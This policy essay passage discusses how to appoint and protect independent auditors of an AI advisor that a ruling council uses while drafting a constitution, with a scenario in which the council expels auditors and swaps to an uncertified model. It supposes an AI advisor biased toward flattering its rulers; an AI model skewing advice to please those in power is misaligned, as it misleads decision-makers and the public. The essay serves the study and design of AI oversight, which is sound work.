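| Lottery from an accredited pool | Removes the choice; needs a separate fund | No help | No help | Removes the group's choice of replacement |
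| Developer's outside trust | Can do both | Can supply whatever the developer holds | Can publish abroad | Works until the group changes supplier |

A legislature or court is the most familiar choice for appointing auditors and has the best claim to act for the public. But a ruling group's legislature probably does what the group wants, so this option mostly suits countries where the group's control is incomplete, or where people can set up the audit before anyone gains full control.

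Rivals have a strong motive to investigate thoroughly. The council's three uneasy members might appoint one team while the four supporters of the article appoint another. Two countries could also appoint auditors for each other's advisors. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, and each accepted inspections because it wanted to conduct its own. But the pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 before they had resumed. Rivals may also agree to audit each other leniently, especially if both enjoy flattering advisors, and each will suspect the other's auditors of spying.

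A foreign or international body can keep its staff, money and files beyond the council's reach, but it needs permission to enter the country. A council that is ideologically wary of foreign influence can easily justify refusing. Using auditors from several countries, including some friendly to the council, would make refusal harder to justify.

A lottery stops the council from picking a friend, provided it cannot influence the list or keep rejecting names. Suppose the pool contains 30 teams and six of them would favour the council. A single draw has a 20% chance of picking one of those six. If two teams must work separately, the chance that both favour the council is

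6/30 × 5/29 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

If the council could strike out as many names as it liked, it would always get friendly auditors. A limit of three strikes does little harm, since it raises the chance that a single draw picks a friendly team only from 20% to 22%. Influence over which teams are on the list does much more harm. If 20 of the 30 teams favoured the council, the chance of drawing two of them would be 44%. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, but a government would have to approve that body's standards. The council's pool would need an accrediting body outside the council's control.

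Unlike the other candidates, the developer of the advisor may already hold the weights and the logs. It could give an outside trust the power to appoint auditors and require any government customer to accept an audit as a condition of service. The board committee that will receive Transluce's full report is a partial model, although it oversees the company rather than its customers. The trust would be useless if the council ran a model on its own computers. The trust's auditors would also have to judge how the developer trained the advisor, so someone other than the developer should choose the trustees.

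It therefore makes sense to give the powers to different institutions, ideally in different countries, so that the council has to defeat several of them to control the audit.

### How the council might try to dismiss its auditors

Suppose the council's members signed an agreement two years ago, while they still needed other parties' support. It has these terms:

- A foundation abroad keeps a list of 30 accredited teams, and a public lottery draws two of them.
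- An endowment in another country already holds five years of their pay.
- A foreign company runs the advisor and sends its logs to both teams directly. One team works in the capital and the other abroad.
- A panel of three retired judges from different countries decides on redactions, and only that panel can dismiss an auditor, for listed reasons and after a hearing.
- Every Monday each team publishes a signed statement that it still has full access. If a statement fails to appear, the foundation announces that the advisor's certificate has lapsed.

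Three weeks before the vote on the article, the team in the capital tells the council that the advisor favours its members by 19 percentage points. The chairman accuses the lead auditor of spying and asks the panel to dismiss her. The panel asks for evidence, receives none and refuses.

The chairman then tries to stop the auditors' pay, but the money is held abroad and the payments continue. On Thursday the police close the office and put the team on a plane. No statement appears on Monday, so the foundation announces that the certificate has lapsed. The uneasy members learn of this more than a week before the vote.

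Meanwhile the team abroad still has the logs. It publishes its own report, based on a smaller sample, and notes what it could not check. The council orders the company to stop sending logs. When the company refuses, the council cancels the contract and installs a model that anyone can download. The new model has no certificate, so no member can honestly cite it as independent support for the article.

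The council has defeated the audit without obtaining a clean report. It can still hold the vote and frighten the uneasy members into silence. A more careful chairman might have kept the auditors in the capital and threatened their families until they signed the Monday statement. The foundation could require a second signature from a colleague abroad who speaks to the team privately each week. This would make such coercion harder to hide but would not prevent it.

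The agreement also depends on the company continuing to supply the logs. The company would stop if the council could arrest its managers, or if it valued the contract more than its reputation, and the team abroad would then have much less to publish.

### When nobody can stop an expulsion

A group with complete control of a territory can expel anyone from it. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, and the following month it announced its withdrawal from the treaty that had let them in. The expulsion alerted the world but did not stop the nuclear weapons programme, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

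Protection can therefore come from arrangements made before the group gains control, from power that someone else still holds, or from making expulsion visible and damaging to the group.

Acting early is the easiest of these, because parties that do not know who will end up in power have a reason to bind whoever does. A faction that expects to lose may value an audit of the winner's advisor more than it fears an audit of its own. After the winner takes control, only the losers still want the rule. But an early agreement has no effect unless someone can later act on it. In the example above, the endowment, the company and the foundation could act because they were all outside the country.

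Visibility helps people judge the advisor as well as the council. Using Bayes' rule again, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the advisor is biased. The outsider also believes that councils with biased advisors expel their auditors 60% of the time, and that other councils do so 10% of the time. After an expulsion, the chance of bias should be

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

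If expulsion carried little penalty, and councils with unbiased advisors also expelled auditors half the time out of ordinary irritation, an expulsion would raise the chance that the advisor is biased only from 30% to 34%. A heavier penalty therefore makes expulsion stronger evidence of bias, as well as deterring it. Foreign governments could impose one by making loans or recognition of the new constitution conditional on a completed audit. Domestic officials could impose another if they had sworn to enforce only a constitution that the council adopted after an audit.

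All of this assumes that the rulers do not hold all the power. If one group controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign endowment, company or lender, and nobody free to read the foundation's announcement. The only protection left would be whatever the group's members still wanted for themselves.

### Accepting an audit voluntarily

Perhaps voluntary audits would be enough. A ruler who wants to reflect well should want to know whether the advisor is biased, and on the hopeful view a secure ruler has little to fear from the answer. Such a ruler would invite auditors without any treaty or endowment, and a ruler who does not care about reflecting well would ignore the findings anyway.

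The AI companies give this argument some support. METR now works inside Anthropic because Anthropic chose to let it in, and a person familiar with the talks, quoted by CNA, said the company became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI's case is less encouraging, because Altman promised employee-like access in September but by November the company had agreed to something much narrower. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between AI companies and the US government, so it did not act from curiosity alone.

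People who want the truth in general may not want it when it embarrasses them. The council might sincerely invite auditors but come to hate them months later, when the auditors question the article that members have spent their lives fighting for. Many members would by then sincerely believe they had a good reason to end the audit, such as the auditors' supposed hostility to the ideology. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and plant operators all agreed that the old reports were unreliable, and the system continued anyway.

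Asking the council, before the audit begins, to give up its power to dismiss the auditors would test its sincerity better than asking whether it wants an audit. A council that expects to welcome the findings loses little by agreeing. It also gains a more convincing report, since a clean one from auditors it could have dismissed would do little to persuade the uneasy members or the exiles.

The council might refuse in good faith, fearing that a foreign auditor would pass on military secrets. In that case, it could keep a limited right to reject individuals on security grounds, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, so long as someone else picks the replacement. Rejecting every version of the arrangement would be harder to excuse.

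Voluntary audits are still worth having, because a well-meaning council would want to correct tampering or accidental bias. They are weakest when the council prefers an advisor that flatters it.

### Auditors' influence over lawful leaders

Auditors whom nobody can dismiss are powerful themselves. Suppose the council came to power lawfully, through a fair election with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. A team of foreigners whom no voter chose would then read its private conversations and learn which members had doubts. The auditors could leak a damaging exchange the day before the vote, delay their report until the council gave up, or threaten to expose one member's doubts unless that member voted their way. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* had a related worry about officials who use executive power without answering to an elected president.

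This is a good reason to limit what auditors can do, and most of the limits are compatible with protecting them. Britain's National Audit Act of 1983 does not entitle the state auditor, when reviewing value for money, to question the merits of the government's policy objectives. The council's auditors should work under a similar rule. They could report that the advisor left out the main objection to the article, but not that the council should reject the article.

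The auditors should also have no power to block a decision. Requiring their approval before the council votes would make them a second government, and even requiring only a report would let them stall. The agreement could give them 60 days to report, after which the council may vote with a public note that the report is missing. The council might then withhold records until the time ran out, so the 60 days should pause while the auditors are waiting for records they are entitled to see.

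Private conversations need protection, so auditors could publish counts and short extracts without naming the member who spoke, and a court in the auditors' home country could prosecute leaks. Each team should serve one short, fixed term so that it does not become a permanent presence at the rulers' court. If the council believed a team was abusing its position, it could present its evidence to the panel of judges, which could dismiss the team and draw another from the pool.

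The auditors would still have some influence over the council. They would choose which questions to ask, and therefore which of the council's beliefs come under suspicion, and even an accurate report could change a close vote. But the advisor already influences the same vote, and whoever trained, instructed or chose it may answer to nobody either. The auditors would at least have to publish their methods and let a second team check their work.
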